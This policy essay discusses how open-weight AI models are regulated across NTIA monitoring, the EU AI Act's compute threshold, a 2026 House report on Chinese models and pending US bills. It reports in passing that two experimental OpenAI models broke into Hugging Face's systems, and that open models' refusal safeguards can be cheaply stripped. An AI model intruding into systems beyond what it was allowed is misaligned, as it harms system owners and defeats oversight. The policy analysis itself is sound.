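In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights. It thought there was too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, but also too little evidence to rule out restrictions on future models. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act. President Biden had requested the report in an executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

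Some of this monitoring happens anyway. CAISI, also part of the Commerce Department, has tested the Chinese models GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which it could do because their published weights were available to download. The weak point of the NTIA's plan is the last step. When CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3, the weights had been public for 20 days, so the government could warn people about the model but could not prevent its release.

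The European Union's AI Act, a binding law, partly exempts developers of open models. They do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they must still publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks, whether or not the weights are public.

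The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Efficient training can keep a strong model below that threshold. DeepSeek reported training V3, the base model for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active at a time. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. The European Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but it has to identify the model and justify the designation.

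The Act also does little about people who alter models. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. The Commission's guidance suggests a threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original, which is far more than it takes to remove a model's refusals.

### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, published the results of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They also considered whether American businesses have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

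The chairmen compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argued that models will be harder to remove, because people can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

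*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, creating an "AI bill of materials" that lists what a product contains, and building American open-weight models.

These measures could reduce dependence on China and help honest businesses find out what they are running. They would do little to prevent misuse, because the rules on federal contracts and bills of materials would not affect attackers. The chairmen point out that people can strip GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars, but people could probably do the same to an American open model with similar abilities.

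They also cite public reports that whoever broke into several large South Korean banks in September and October used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. This is stronger evidence of harm than anything yet known about GLM-5.3. Whether it is evidence against releasing weights depends on how the attacker ran the model, because DeepSeek could have cut off a customer of its online service but not someone using a downloaded copy.

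### Newer bills

Congress is more interested in promoting American open models than in restricting open weights generally. The House Energy and Commerce Committee had the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which Legis1 lists as H.R. 10152, on its agenda for 1 September and has since approved it. Under the bill, according to Rep. Gabe Evans's office, the Commerce Department would publicly compare models from foreign adversaries with American open models on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance. It would also look at safeguards against misuse and at threats involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This resembles the monitoring the NTIA recommended, but the bill also includes support for American developers.

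House members introduced a bill in July that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, after two experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). That could work for a closed model. The government could also order American hosting companies to stop running an open model, but private copies would still work. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes a bipartisan House draft bill that includes studies of cybersecurity and open-source models. Either bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027.

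The president could also act without a new law. In Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle*, the analyst Paul Triolo lists possible grounds for an order against Chinese models, including procurement rules, supply-chain powers and a national emergency. Businesses are already resisting. Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made this appeal on 2 December.

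### Objections and replies

Critics fear that rules would entrench the largest companies. A $2 million audit would add 40 per cent to the cost of a model that took $5 million to train, but only 0.2 per cent to that of a $1 billion model. Tse and colleagues reply that their framework covers only a narrow group of models near the frontier, whose developers are mostly well funded. This is a good answer for audits but a weaker one for strict liability, because a small laboratory could face a claim far larger than its total assets, while a very large company could survive one.

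Restrictions would also harm research. The Stanford researchers argued that the few teams able to build large models could not think of every useful application or test. Verified access helps people with credentials, but a committee might have rejected most of EleutherAI's early members. A sandbox would help interpretability researchers only if it let them change values inside the model on the developer's servers.

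Another worry is that rules would never loosen. Training GPT-2 became so cheap within five years that a ban written for it would have been absurd. Tse and colleagues would let limits rise as defences improve, and Özcan and colleagues think better ways of tracing models could allow more openness. But officials may hesitate to relax a limit, because people will blame them for an attack and hardly notice the research that the limit prevented. A legislature could counter this by making each restriction expire after a year unless the regulator publishes evidence for renewing it.

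The hardest objection to answer is that the rules are unenforceable.

| Rule | Weights published abroad | Copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Staged-release board | No effect unless the foreign developer cooperates | No effect |
| Tiered release | Works only if other countries adopt similar limits | No effect |
| The 2026 framework | Z.ai and others can follow it voluntarily | Hosting sites can trace and remove altered versions |
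| Strict liability | Reaches developers with money or customers in the country | The original developer might have to pay, if a victim can identify the model |
| NTIA monitoring | The government can test any published model | Test results can warn defenders |
| EU AI Act | Applies to foreign developers that offer models in the EU | Regulators can press known businesses, but not anonymous users |
| House chairmen's proposals | Would keep Chinese models out of some American workplaces | A bill of materials would help businesses find copies |

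Domestic rules can still be useful despite what the table shows. Few developers can train a model near the frontier, so a country that is home to one of them can delay the first public copy, even if a developer in another country catches up in a few months. Once a model is public, rules have to target something other than its release. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a Stanford policy brief summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), encourages policymakers to look for "downstream choke points", which are later steps that an attacker cannot avoid. For example, a DNA manufacturer that checks its orders can stop a would-be bioterrorist whichever model they used and wherever it came from. Cybersecurity has no equally narrow choke point, because an attacker with a working exploit does not need to buy anything from a supplier who might refuse.

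China's government can do more than any other to limit future releases, since most of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese. The House chairmen cite reports that the Chinese government has considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. In August, CNAS (2026) argued against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks, and called for direct US action to weaken China's AI developers. Such action could delay future releases if it worked, but it might also make it harder to persuade China to restrict them.
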